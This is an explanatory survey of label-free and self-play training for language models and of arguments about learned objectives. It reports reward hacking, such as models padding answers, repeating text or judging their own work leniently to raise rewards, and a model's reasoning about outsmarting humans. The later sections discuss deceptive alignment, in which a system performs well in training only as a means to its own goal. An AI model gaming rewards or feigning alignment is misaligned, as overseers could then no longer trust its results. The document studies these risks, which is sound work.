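He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training with true answers. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. They also say the test needs no true answers. But they define collapse as the point where reward accuracy falls below 1%, and reward accuracy can't be calculated without the answer key. It is the share of attempts for which the vote and the key give the same reward. In the example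 with eight attempts, they give the same reward only for the attempt that answered 9, so reward accuracy is 12.5%.

The same difficulty makes it hard to stop training in time. The reward keeps rising during a collapse, so developers can't use it to detect one, and they need test questions with known answers to pick a good version. Of the four questions to ask about a learning system, the most important here is who picks among the trained versions.

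### What each reward encourages besides correct answers

Confidence rewards differ in how a model can raise them without answering better. One such reward is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token answer about 0.00003. In the comparison by He and colleagues, models trained on this reward wrote shorter and shorter answers and left out the reasoning.

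Averaging over tokens removes the advantage of short answers but rewards repetition. Once a model has written the same phrase several times, it can predict the next repetition with near certainty, and each repetition improves the average. Models trained to have low average entropy therefore filled their answers with repeated text. In an extreme case, Zhao and colleagues saw a 1.5-billion-parameter model reply to every prompt with the same character after a few updates.

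Majority voting and self-certainty got worse more slowly. A vote counts only final answers, so padding or shortening the reasoning doesn't directly increase the reward. Self-certainty was also unusually stable when the researchers changed the number of attempts, though it improved the model less. He and colleagues call collapse inevitable for all confidence rewards, but some of their runs with self-certainty had not collapsed when they ended. Their claim is better supported for majority voting, which they tested for longer.

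The evidence from Zhao and colleagues that Intuitor is stable is also limited. Self-certainty held its level over two passes through their 7,500 problems, while an entropy reward declined. But at 128 problems per update, two passes take only about 117 updates, far short of 1,000. They also found Intuitor sensitive to its settings. A learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ made a 7-billion-parameter model worse after a brief improvement, while 1 × 10⁻⁶ worked.

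### Small sets of questions

Training on these rewards does not always lead to collapse. He et al. trained the same model on random subsets of DAPO-17k for 600 updates each. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, even though it trained on each of the 32 problems 600 times, but it collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32 and 512 problems from three random starting points and got the same result each time.

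Their explanation is that a small training set changes the model only locally. The model diverged from its original version by 0.057 after training on 32 problems, and by about twice as much after training on 512. The explanation fits the results, but they don't prove that the larger divergence caused the collapse.

It also makes majority voting suitable for training a model on the questions it has to answer, the use that gave TTRL its name. The researchers did this with the 40 problems of AMC23, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy on those problems rose and then held steady, and accuracy on AIME24, a harder competition, also improved.

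Training improved accuracy even when the votes were wrong. The researchers picked 32 problems on which more than 40% of 64 attempts agreed on a wrong answer, which won the vote. After 100 updates, none of the votes used in training was correct and the model had become confident in 32 wrong answers, but its accuracy on AIME24 and AMC23 had gone up.

A smaller experiment may help explain why this happens. The researchers trained the model on single problems for which its most confident attempts were mostly wrong, then tested it on two other problems. Its answers to both changed from wrong to right. Both problems had also improved when the model trained on them directly, so its most confident attempts at them were already usually right. Training on any problem seems to make the model give the answers it is most confident in more consistently on all problems, which helps where those answers are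 right. Two favourably chosen test problems can't show how common that is. Early gains may also come from learning the expected answer format, a possibility He and colleagues cite from earlier work, and a model can learn the format from wrong answers too.

Rewarding confidence can also prepare a model for ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model for one pass with self-certainty and a second pass with true answers. It scored 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with true answers. Adding the two signals in equal parts did not help. This result comes from only one model and one data set, but limiting confidence rewards to the first pass avoids the long runs in which collapse occurs.

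### Attempts to make the signal more reliable

Several later methods still base the reward on the model's own answers but try to filter out bad votes. Among those Tang and colleagues describe, SCRL accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions and also penalises answers that are probably wrong. Co-rewarding takes its votes from a slowly changing copy of the model. RESTRAIN gives less weight to questions on which the attempts disagree, and DARE uses the whole distribution of answers instead of only the most common one.

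Tang and colleagues' own method, SpeCal, uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute while it writes. The model attempts each question eight times. SpeCal averages the hidden states from each attempt into one list, then makes two adjustments.

The first adjustment sets how much the model learns from the question as a whole. It depends on how widely the eight lists are spread and on how many independent directions they vary in. Eight lists can vary in at most seven directions, and the weight is

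w = spread × exp(−(η − 0.45)² / (2 × 0.25²))

where η is the effective number of directions divided by seven. If all the variation lies along one direction, the second factor is 0.47. If it is equal in all seven, the factor is 0.09. It reaches its maximum of 1 at about three directions. The idea is that nearly identical attempts offer nothing to compare, while attempts that differ in every possible way have no common structure.

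The second adjustment changes the weight given to each attempt but not the reward. For each attempt, the program finds the main directions in which the other seven vary. The attempt gets more weight if its difference from their average lies mostly along those directions, and less if it lies mostly outside them.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests and three tests of general reasoning. Tang and colleagues ran every method themselves for 500 updates on difficult problems from the DeepMath-103K collection.

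| Training | Qwen3-8B-Base: maths | Qwen3-8B-Base: general | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: maths | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 29.3% | 37.7% | 18.9% |
| Self-certainty | 36.6% | 47.5% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 42.7% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 36.5% |
| Majority vote with SpeCal | 45.6% | 67.3% | 50.3% | 50.9% |
| True answers | 46.7% | 70.0% | 51.1% | 45.1% |

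In mathematics, SpeCal closes most of the gap to training with true answers. On general reasoning, the second model did better with SpeCal than with true answers. Self-certainty did much worse here than in Zhao and colleagues' work, so its earlier success does not carry over to every model and set of problems.

These results do not overturn the limit that He and colleagues found. Models trained with plain majority voting were also well above the untrained models after 500 updates, so the comparison measures how much a model gains before any collapse and does not establish whether one would follow. At 128 problems per update, the models went through 64,000 problems, about as many as the most stable run on DAPO-17k had before it failed. But that run made twice as many updates and used a smaller model and different problems, so the two are hard to compare.

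There is also reason to expect only a delay. Tang and colleagues prove that answers and hidden states together carry at least as much information about a vote's reliability as the answers alone. This would be true of any additional data, and the proof does not show that SpeCal's weights extract that information. If most attempts make the same mistake in similar ways, their hidden states could look well organised, and SpeCal would then strengthen the mistake.

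### Rewards from a verifier or a text corpus

He and colleagues conclude that longer training needs rewards that do not come from the model's own state, and they describe two sources. One is unlabelled text. In a method called RPT, the model reasons about the next token in a document and gets a reward for predicting it correctly. The text does not change as the model trains, and more text provides more rewards.

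The other source is a verifier, a program or rule that checks answers independently. It is useful where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. For example, integrating a function can be difficult, but a program can test a proposed solution by calculating its values at a few points. Unlike a majority vote, a proof checker also applies the same rules to strong and weak models.

A judge that is independent of the learner helps only if it measures the right thing, as an experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows. They measured self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model, so that the judge no longer changed with the learner. After about 100 updates, the learner was raising its score by adding a second, already solved problem to each answer. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the learner's current version measured self-certainty.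 Many tasks have no proof checker or equivalent to serve as a fixed judge.

He and colleagues' experiment in support of external rewards is also not a clean test of them, because the model judged its own solutions. They trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 7 + 5 to make 26. The model wrote a solution and then, in reply to a second prompt, judged whether it was correct. Solution accuracy rose further than with an entropy reward. Around update 200, the model began to gain reward by judging its solutions too leniently, but its judgements then became more accurate again and solution accuracy kept improving.

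However, the judge was the model in training, so its verdicts were not external feedback. The judging was also fragile, since the 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two checking prompts. A version already trained to follow instructions learned with both and rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. This is good evidence that a model's judgement is a better guide when checking is easy, but not that an independent verifier would prevent collapse. Absolute Zero, which writes its own programming tasks, does use an independent verifier, because a computer runs the code.

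## Systems that write their own training tasks

Training on a majority vote doesn't require an answer key, but someone still has to write the questions. Some systems write their own, using a proposer that makes up tasks and a solver that attempts them. The same network can play both roles. The outcome of each attempt trains the solver, and usually the proposer too, so that the next tasks suit a slightly better solver.

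When a system writes its own training tasks, something other than a person has to determine whether an answer is right and whether the task was worth practising. A competent solver learns nothing from 2 + 2, even though the answer is certain. It also learns nothing from a question it never gets right, because every attempt gets the same reward.

### Games, where the rules supply the result

The best-known case is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses these to search ahead while playing against itself, and learns from the result of each game. It began with random play, knowing only the rules. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess)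 and Go within 24 hours, and beat a world-champion program in each.

In self-play, a program trains by playing against itself, and the opponent determines how hard the task is. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game, so the results don't show which moves were better. In self-play, the opponent is always about as strong as the program, so either side can win, and the difficulty rises as the program improves.

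The method worked for three games, but each game needed its own network. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. The method also depends on complete and exact rules, which few tasks outside games have. Such rules let a computer play any number of games and score each one correctly.

### Absolute Zero, where running code checks the answers

Computer programs are an exception, because a computer can run them and see what happens. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a loop on this. (Andrew Zhao, the first author, is not the Zhao who introduced Intuitor.) One language model both proposes and solves, and each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 1, the input is 5 and the output is 11. The model practises three kinds of task:

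- **Deduction:** given the program and the input 5, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output 11, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** given some inputs with their outputs and a short description, write a program that also works on pairs the solver has not seen.

For deduction and abduction, the model writes only the program and the input, and Python computes the output, so the answer is correct even if the model could not have worked it out. Python also filters out programs that crash, that load certain risky packages, or that give different outputs when run twice.

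The solver gets a reward for each correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

With eight attempts, a task solved four times earns the proposer a reward of 0.5, and a task solved once earns 0.875. The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the solver ever gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty.

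Python checks the solver's answers, and the result for a given answer doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so this feedback is external. The proposer's reward is intrinsic because it does depend on them, and it falls for the same task as the solver improves.

In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 specialised in code improved its average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6%. In mathematics alone, the new model scored 39.1%, lower than several models trained on human-written mathematics problems, the best of which scored 45.8%. Still, its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points even though it had practised only on programs. Models trained on human-written programming problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

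The title refers only to the tasks. The loop started from a single example program, which returns its input unchanged, but the model had already trained on a huge amount of human text and code. Stronger starting models gained more. The average score rose by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-written problems.

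Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the proposer's training contributed, using the general 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 39.8% before training and 46.8% after the full method. It still reached 45.4% when they trained only the solver and gave the proposer no reward. Most of the gain therefore came from practising on tasks that the pretrained model could already write. The score was lower, at 43.8%, when the proposer was not shown earlier tasks or asked to write something different, so variety mattered more than the proposer's reward.

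The Llama version occasionally produced disturbing reasoning, including an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". This doesn't show that the model acted on that aim, but Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need human oversight.

### R-Zero, where the solver's uncertainty sets the difficulty

A computer can't check most questions by running them. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore did without a verifier. They start with two copies of the same language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

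r = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

A question's score is 1 when five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 when eight agree and 0 when all ten do. The program subtracts a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. If a fifth of the batch is worded similarly, each of those questions loses 0.2.

The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the program keeps those on which between three and seven answers agree. The Solver trains on these, treating the majority answer as correct, and the cycle starts again with the new Solver.

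The Solver's answers determine both the label and the difficulty, so neither model receives external feedback. But disagreement among the answers doesn't show whether a question is hard or flawed. If a word problem omits a number needed to solve it, the answers will vary just as they would on a difficult proof. The filter removes the worst of these flawed questions. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter model's average on tests of general reasoning fell from 31.2% to 26.7%, close to the 26.3% it scored before any training.

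With the filter, this model's average score on mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 48.1% after one round and 49.1% after three, but fell to 46.5% after four. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues found that scores eventually fell at every model size they tested, though every model stayed above its starting score.

One likely cause is that the labels got worse as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and compared the majority-vote labels with GPT-4o's answers, which they treated as correct. The share of correct labels fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o makes mistakes, but one would expect such a decline from a majority vote on questions chosen because the Solver's answers to them vary.

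R-Zero also depends heavily on its starting model. The 8-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose from 48.6% to 52.1% when an untrained Challenger wrote the questions, and to 53.7% with the full method. Like other confidence rewards, R-Zero may be most useful as preparation for further training. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 2.35 points higher when it trained with R-Zero before human-labelled problems than when it trained on the labelled problems alone.

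### Why the loops level off

Another proposed explanation for the decline, besides wrong labels, is that the questions look varied but keep exercising the same skills (*R-Diverse*, 2026). R-Zero compares questions only within a batch, so themes can return in later rounds. It also compares only their wording, so it can treat a question about trains and one about water pipes as different even if both need exactly the same calculation.

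In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied a loop for programming tasks. They argue that such loops often produce more data without giving the next round anything more to learn. Their proposed remedies include larger models and material from outside the loop. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) supplies outside material by showing the Challenger a few human-written examples. *J-Zero* (2026) instead adds a judge as a third role.

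*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues more generally that a closed loop cannot add information on its own. However, a learner with limited computing power can gain from computation alone. The rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, but AlphaZero had to play many games to find good moves. A loop can keep producing results that the learner could not have predicted if it includes a system that applies exact rules, such as a Go simulator or a Python interpreter, but not if it contains only the model's own judgments.

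### Starting from random parameters

Absolute Zero and R-Zero begin with pretrained models, so their results can't show what a loop could produce by itself. In September 2026, Cowsik and colleagues introduced a system that uses no pretrained model. Its two networks have the same design and start with random parameters. The generator writes programs, a simple machine runs them, and the learner predicts the output one byte at a time. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and computers store text, images and sound as sequences of bytes.

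The programs use a variant of Brainfuck, a language with only eight instructions. They move along a row of cells, add or subtract 1, repeat a section, read a random byte, or output the current cell. For example, the program

+[.++]

adds 1 to an empty cell, then repeatedly outputs the cell and adds 2, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. The square brackets mark the section to repeat for as long as the cell is not zero. Counting wraps round after 255, so this cell only ever holds odd numbers and never reaches zero.

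Such a language can express any computation given enough time and memory, so the generator is not limited to a particular kind of pattern. Every string of instructions runs, because the machine ignores unmatched brackets and stops programs that take too long. The researchers added ten shortcuts for operations such as clearing a cell, partly because these operations appear often in programs written by people.

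In each round, the generator writes new programs, and the system adds some earlier programs and slightly altered copies of successful ones. The learner takes one gradient step on the outputs of all these programs, using the ordinary next-symbol loss. The generator then updates according to its rewards. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from a fixed distribution that, like Solomonoff's, favours short programs.

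### A reward for building on what the learner has learned

Cowsik and colleagues rejected a reward for hard-to-predict outputs because the generator could earn it by adding random bytes to a simple sequence. This is a version of the noisy-TV problem in which the system can produce the noise itself.

Their solution compares what a new output would teach the learner with what it has been learning. For each program, the reward is

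r = |Σⱼ Pⱼ gⱼ dⱼ|

The sum runs over all the learner's parameters. For parameter j, gⱼ is the gradient of the loss on the program's output, which shows how the output would change that parameter. dⱼ is the parameter's value halfway through the training so far, minus its present value. Pⱼ is a weight based on the training algorithm's current step size for that parameter.

Suppose the learner has two parameters and both weights are 1. Since the halfway point, the first parameter has risen by 2 and the second has ended where it started, so d is (−2, 0).

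| Program's output | Gradient g | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Already predicted perfectly | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Random bytes | (0, 5) | 0 |
| Extends a pattern the learner has begun to learn | (−3, 1) | 6 |

A gradient of −3 means raising the first parameter further would lower the loss, which is the direction training has already taken. Random bytes can also produce large gradients, but these point in a different direction each time and mostly cancel over many rounds. In a real network, the reward for noise would be small but not exactly zero.

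Because of the absolute value, an output that pushed the first parameter back down by the same amount would also earn 6. The researchers chose this formula after trying several at a small scale. The table shows the loss, in bits per byte, for some of their tests with 1-million-parameter models. Guessing evenly among all 256 byte values would give a loss of 8.

| Reward for the generator | Web text | C code | Images | Speech |
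|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen formula | 5.34 | 4.16 | 5.96 | 2.27 |
| Without the absolute value | 5.06 | 4.10 | 6.14 | 2.45 |
| Same rewards, shuffled among the programs | 5.96 | 4.79 | 7.14 | 2.91 |
| Only the latest step, not half of training | 6.39 | 4.95 | 7.22 | 3.39 |
| Measured fall in loss after the update | 7.40 | 6.37 | 7.59 | 3.67 |
| No generator, random programs | 7.75 | 7.92 | 7.83 | 3.93 |
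| Chosen formula with its sign reversed | 10.62 | 10.60 | 10.59 | 7.67 |

The fall in loss measures learning progress most directly, but it did much worse than the chosen formula. The fall from a single update is noisy, whereas a comparison across half of training averages over many updates. Taking the absolute value improved results on images and speech but slightly worsened them on text and code.

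The results for shuffled rewards are harder to interpret. Shuffling removes all information about which programs were useful, and Cowsik and colleagues stress that it raised the loss in every column. But on text, shuffled rewards produced about three quarters of the improvement over random programs, compared with little more than a third on images. Other parts of the procedure, perhaps reusing and altering earlier programs, must therefore contribute a good deal.

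### Results on data the learner had never seen

The researchers then tested larger models on real data without any further training. The loss fell along a power law as they used more computing power C:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

More computation of this kind would not reduce the loss below E, and α determines how quickly the loss approaches E. For web text α was 0.123, so ten times the computation removes about 25% of the loss above E. For speech stored at low precision α was 0.260, so the same increase removes about 45%. Studies that trained models directly on text found exponents between 0.048 and 0.099.

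The exponents measure rates of improvement, not how good the predictions are. A 1-million-parameter learner needed 5.34 bits per byte on web text, whereas Llama 2 compressed Wikipedia to about 0.7 bits per byte. The gap is unsurprising, since Llama 2 is 7,000 times as large and was trained on human text, but it shows how far these learners are from useful language models.

A network can predict English without having been trained on any because it adapts to the earlier part of each sequence. In the DNA data, for instance, only eight of the 256 byte values occur. A model that treats all 256 values as equally likely would average 8 bits per byte, and one that treats only those eight as equally likely would average 3. The 1-million-parameter learner averaged 2.29 bits, so it must have inferred from the sequence which values occur and found some further regularity.

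Cowsik and colleagues compared self-play with two kinds of ready-made training data. The first was programs drawn from a fixed distribution over the same language. With these, the loss fell far more slowly than with self-play, even though the distribution covered every possible program. The second was strings generated by random grammars, which are small sets of rules for building strings out of nested parts, as sentences are built from phrases. Grammars did better than self-play on text and code, which have this kind of structure, but self-play did much better on images, music and speech.

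The generator's programs also improved during self-play. New learners had lower losses on text, audio and images when trained on programs from later stages, and these programs had higher epiplexity. By round 512, the generator had produced Fibonacci sequences, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, and geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences, all wrapping round at 256. The researchers found none of these in 164 million randomly drawn programs. They have not tested whether learning such sequences accounts for the lower losses on real data.

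The learner could also pick up a new task from examples, with no change to its parameters. After enough examples, it was almost always right at reversing a string, looking up pairs it had seen earlier, and tracking items added to and removed from a stack. It also improved at finding the largest or smallest of several numbers and adding two numbers. When adding, it first copied earlier bytes, then became less certain. After about four examples it got the lower half of the binary digits right, and by eight it was getting the upper half right too. Learners trained on the fixed program distribution showed little of this ability, and those trained on grammars did well only at looking up pairs.

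### Human choices and missing facts

All these models had fewer than 25 million parameters and could use at most 4,096 bytes of context. Nobody has shown that the trend continues at the size of a useful language model, and the researchers expect that larger models may need a richer programming language.

Despite its title, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* also used some real data. No gradient step used it, but the researchers chose learning rates and other settings by testing trained versions on web text and DNA. They couldn't compare settings by their loss on generated programs, because the generator keeps changing the programs. The improvement on images, speech and music, which they didn't use for tuning, is better evidence of transfer.

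To explain the results, Cowsik and colleagues divide what data can teach into two parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

A, B and C are constants, and N is the size of the model. D_c is the amount of contingent information, such as the names of cities or the spelling of English words, and D_u is the amount of universal structure, such as copying, repetition and nesting. Self-play increases only D_u, so the term for contingent information stays constant and raises the lowest value the formula can reach. The formula would produce the observed power law if D_u also grew as a power of training time, but the researchers assume this growth and have not measured it.

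No amount of this training could therefore teach a model the capital of France. *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the researchers stressed this point. They see the method as a possible preparation for ordinary training. In a small test, a model that started from the self-play parameters needed 320 million tokens of audio data to finish training, compared with 496 million for one that started from random parameters. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. These savings don't account for the computation used in self-play, and the difference in loss was much smaller by the end of training.

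### How far learning without human data can go

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, is the most prominent advocate of learners that need no human data. He and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents will come to learn mainly from their own experience. Human examples are limited in number and content, so a learner that imitates them has little left to learn from once it matches the people who wrote them. A learner that creates its own experience gets harder material as it improves. AlphaZero is the best evidence for this. Earlier chess programs relied on knowledge that people had written into them, and AlphaZero beat the strongest of them without such knowledge. Zhao and colleagues end their paper with the essay's title, and Cowsik and colleagues cite the essay in support of the idea that computation alone could sustain improvement.

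Sutton does not think self-made data will be enough. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, call synthetic data "a big mistake". They have a stake in the question because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. They argue from the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Any model of the world, they argue, is therefore an approximation that soon needs correcting, and only further contact with the world can correct it.

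This doesn't contradict the essay. A robot that tries to open a door and fails has learned from experience without human data, but the door supplied feedback that a program writing sequences for itself doesn't get from the world. Silver and Sutton agree that agents can do without human examples, so the dispute is over whether a computer can also generate a substitute for the world.

One reply is that simulators will catch up as computers get faster. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises Javed and Sutton's answer that more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to model. The paper also offers a counterargument based on the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different AI models are converging on a shared picture of reality. If so, training on sufficiently varied simulated tasks might lead an agent to the same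 picture, and it could move to the real world without further training.

Sutton and Javed have some theoretical support. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, shows that a network that only approximates a universal predictor can make large errors on complex sources. Suwandi's bound on these errors doubles with every extra bit needed to describe the source, so it guarantees almost nothing for a source as complicated as a city.

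AlphaZero is weak evidence about the wider world, because a Go simulator reproduces the game exactly. The zero-data experiment is better evidence, since its learner improved on photographs and speech that no part of the system had seen. That counts against dismissing synthetic data altogether. But the synthetic data could not supply the facts Sutton and Javed have in mind, and the head start it gave had mostly disappeared once the models had trained on enough real data.

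## Whether a trained system acquires goals of its own

The Llama version of Absolute Zero wrote a passage about outsmarting humans and other machines, although its reward depended only on programming tasks. The passage could reflect a goal the model had acquired, or the model could have been imitating science fiction from its original training text. To tell these apart, we need to know what it means for a trained system to have an objective.

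### Three meanings of "objective"

A system's training objective is the loss or reward that the learning algorithm uses to adjust the system. Its behavioural objective is the goal that best fits what it does. A learned objective is a goal that the system represents and uses to choose between plans. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a learned objective a mesa-objective, from a Greek word for "below".

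"Risks from Learned Optimization" counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for anything. A person did the searching earlier, while working out a good way to close bottles.

The main example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and all the doors in the training mazes are red. Suppose it then enters a maze with a blue door and a red vase. The table shows two ways to score its possible routes.

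| Where the agent goes | Score for reaching a door | Score for reaching something red |
|---|---|---|
| Training maze: the red door | 1 | 1 |
| New maze: the blue door | 1 | 0 |
| New maze: the red vase | 0 | 1 |

The two scores always agree in the training mazes, so more training there would not separate them. The agent was trained to reach doors, but if it goes to the vase in the new maze, its behaviour fits the objective of reaching red things.

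Going to the vase still doesn't show that the agent has a learned objective. The network might contain only a reflex that turns the agent towards red pixels, or it might predict where each route leads and choose one that ends at something red. Blocking the direct path would help distinguish these cases, because a planner would look for a way round, while a simple reflex would leave the agent pushing against the wall. But a large collection of reflexes could also get the agent around many obstacles, so behaviour gives only indirect evidence about what happens inside the network.

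Fitting an objective to behaviour is also too easy. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap's behaviour fits the objective of behaving exactly like a bottle cap.

### How training could produce an optimiser

Their argument that a trained system could pursue the wrong objective goes roughly as follows:

1. Training searches through possible settings of a network's parameters for those that do well on the training objective. It does not specify how the network must get its results.
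2. With some of these settings, the network itself searches for plans or answers that score well on an objective it represents.
3. On some tasks, a network that searches does better than one that relies on stored rules of thumb, so training may find such a network.
4. Training scores the network only on the training data, so it cannot distinguish between learned objectives that produce the same behaviour there.
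5. Some of those objectives produce different behaviour elsewhere.
6. Therefore, training can produce a system that competently pursues an objective that matches the training objective only on the training data.

There is good evidence that trained networks can themselves carry out optimisation. Researchers have built networks that plan as part of their computation, and others have shown that networks can learn optimisation algorithms. Small transformers have also learned to perform gradient descent on examples in a prompt. However, those transformers reduced the error on the examples, which is close to what they were trained to do, so they don't show that a learned objective will differ from the training objective.

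The third premise is the least certain, because rules of thumb may be enough for many tasks. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions under which training produces optimisers are very poorly understood. They also assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, which they say needs further work. The argument therefore shows that a trained system could acquire its own goals, but not how likely this is.

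The possibility matters because a system with the wrong objective can keep its skills. An agent confused by blue doors will wander the maze, whereas one that has learned to seek red things will find the vase efficiently. Inner alignment is Hubinger and colleagues' term for the problem of making a learned objective match the training objective. Outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective match what the designers want.

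A system might behave well during training even if its goal differs from the intended one. In what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, the system understands its training objective and does well on it only as a means to its own goal. During training, it would look the same as a system that had learned the intended objective.

### Evolution and human goals

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument with evolution, which selects organisms roughly by their reproductive success. Most organisms, such as plants, follow inherited rules of thumb. Humans also plan, but rarely to spread their genes, and some decide not to have children. Evolution therefore produced optimisers whose goals differ from the measure by which it selected them.

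Hubinger and colleagues say the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny and offer it mainly as an illustration. One weakness is that evolution does not set most human goals directly. The forum essay *Two notions of a goal* argues that humans are born with very few target states, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback during their lives. A wish to become a doctor, for example, comes from years of experience.

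Training a network may therefore be more like learning within one lifetime than like evolution. Evolution is an outer loop that only shapes how that learning works, whereas gradient descent changes the network's own parameters and can correct them after every batch of data instead of once per generation. This could leave less room for a mismatch than evolution did.

The difference makes human history a weaker guide to how often training will go wrong. It does not refute the argument, because frequent corrections still can't separate red things from doors if every door in the training data is red. Human evolution shows that a selection process can produce planners whose goals differ from what it selected for, but it does not show that gradient descent usually will.

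### Whether a system comes to want its reward

Alex Turner objects to a different inference, that a system trained on reward will come to want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing its task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimiser if it skipped the pizza whenever it could get the reward without eating.

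The update rule of REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning method, shows why this need not happen:

θ ← θ + α r ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α for the learning rate, r for the reward, and π(a | s) for the probability of taking action a in situation s. When the agent eats pizza and r is 1, the update makes the actions that led to the pizza more probable. The reward only sets the size and direction of the change, and the formula doesn't require the policy to represent the reward or plan for it. If a button elsewhere would give the same reward without any pizza, but the agent has never pressed it, no update directly reinforces pressing it.

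But if the agent presses the button during training, the same formula makes that action more likely too. Whether the agent becomes a reward optimiser therefore depends on which actions it tries and how the network generalises.

Turner later added that the essay concerns policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world, such as REINFORCE and PPO. The writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, according to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. The simulated bird that searched for worms is a plausible example, because its designers built it to plan for reward.

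Turner's objection is therefore convincing against the claim that training on reward must produce a desire for reward, but it doesn't refute the argument about learned objectives. An agent that seeks red things rather than its reward is an example of the mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

### The case that a pure predictor has no goals

Language models are first trained only to predict text. The essay *Simulators* (2022) argues that such a model is better understood as a simulator than as an agent. It compares the model to a law of physics, which determines how people, rocks and storms behave without sharing anyone's aims. The model can write the part of a smuggler planning a journey, then that of the customs officer who stops him. If the scene changes, both characters disappear, and nothing in the model's training objective favours keeping them.

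The essay's prediction orthogonality thesis holds that a predictor can simulate agents with any objective and any level of skill up to its own. For example, a model that accurately simulates a bad chess player has to make bad moves, even if it could play better.

Pretraining also gives the model no incentive to influence its future input, because the model predicts text that people have already written, and its predictions don't change what comes next. By contrast, a model rewarded for its own confidence can increase its reward by repeating itself.

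In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues call a predictor myopic if it makes each prediction as accurate as possible without trying to make later ones easier. They think a system trained to predict is more likely to acquire the intended objective than one trained for other tasks, because prediction is a simple objective.

But they also say that a network with a low prediction loss could be something else, such as a loose collection of rules of thumb, an agent that tries to maximise its long-run accuracy, or a deceptive agent that wants power. The loss alone doesn't show which one training has produced. *Simulators* likewise limits its claim to models whose internal objective matches the training objective. The simulator view is a good account of what pretraining rewards, but it leaves open what the network has learned. Chatbots are also trained further with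 rewards, so they are not pure predictors.

### How a predictor without goals could cause harm

A predictor can produce harmful text without having goals of its own, because it may be predicting what someone with goals would write. If a program carries out the actions that a simulated smuggler describes, they have the same effects as if a real smuggler had chosen them.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* focuses mostly on models that predict the output of other AI systems. In 1990, the best guess about who had played an exceptionally strong game of chess would have been a human grandmaster, but by 2022 it would have been a computer. Similarly, asking a model for work beyond what humans are likely to produce makes an AI a more probable author.

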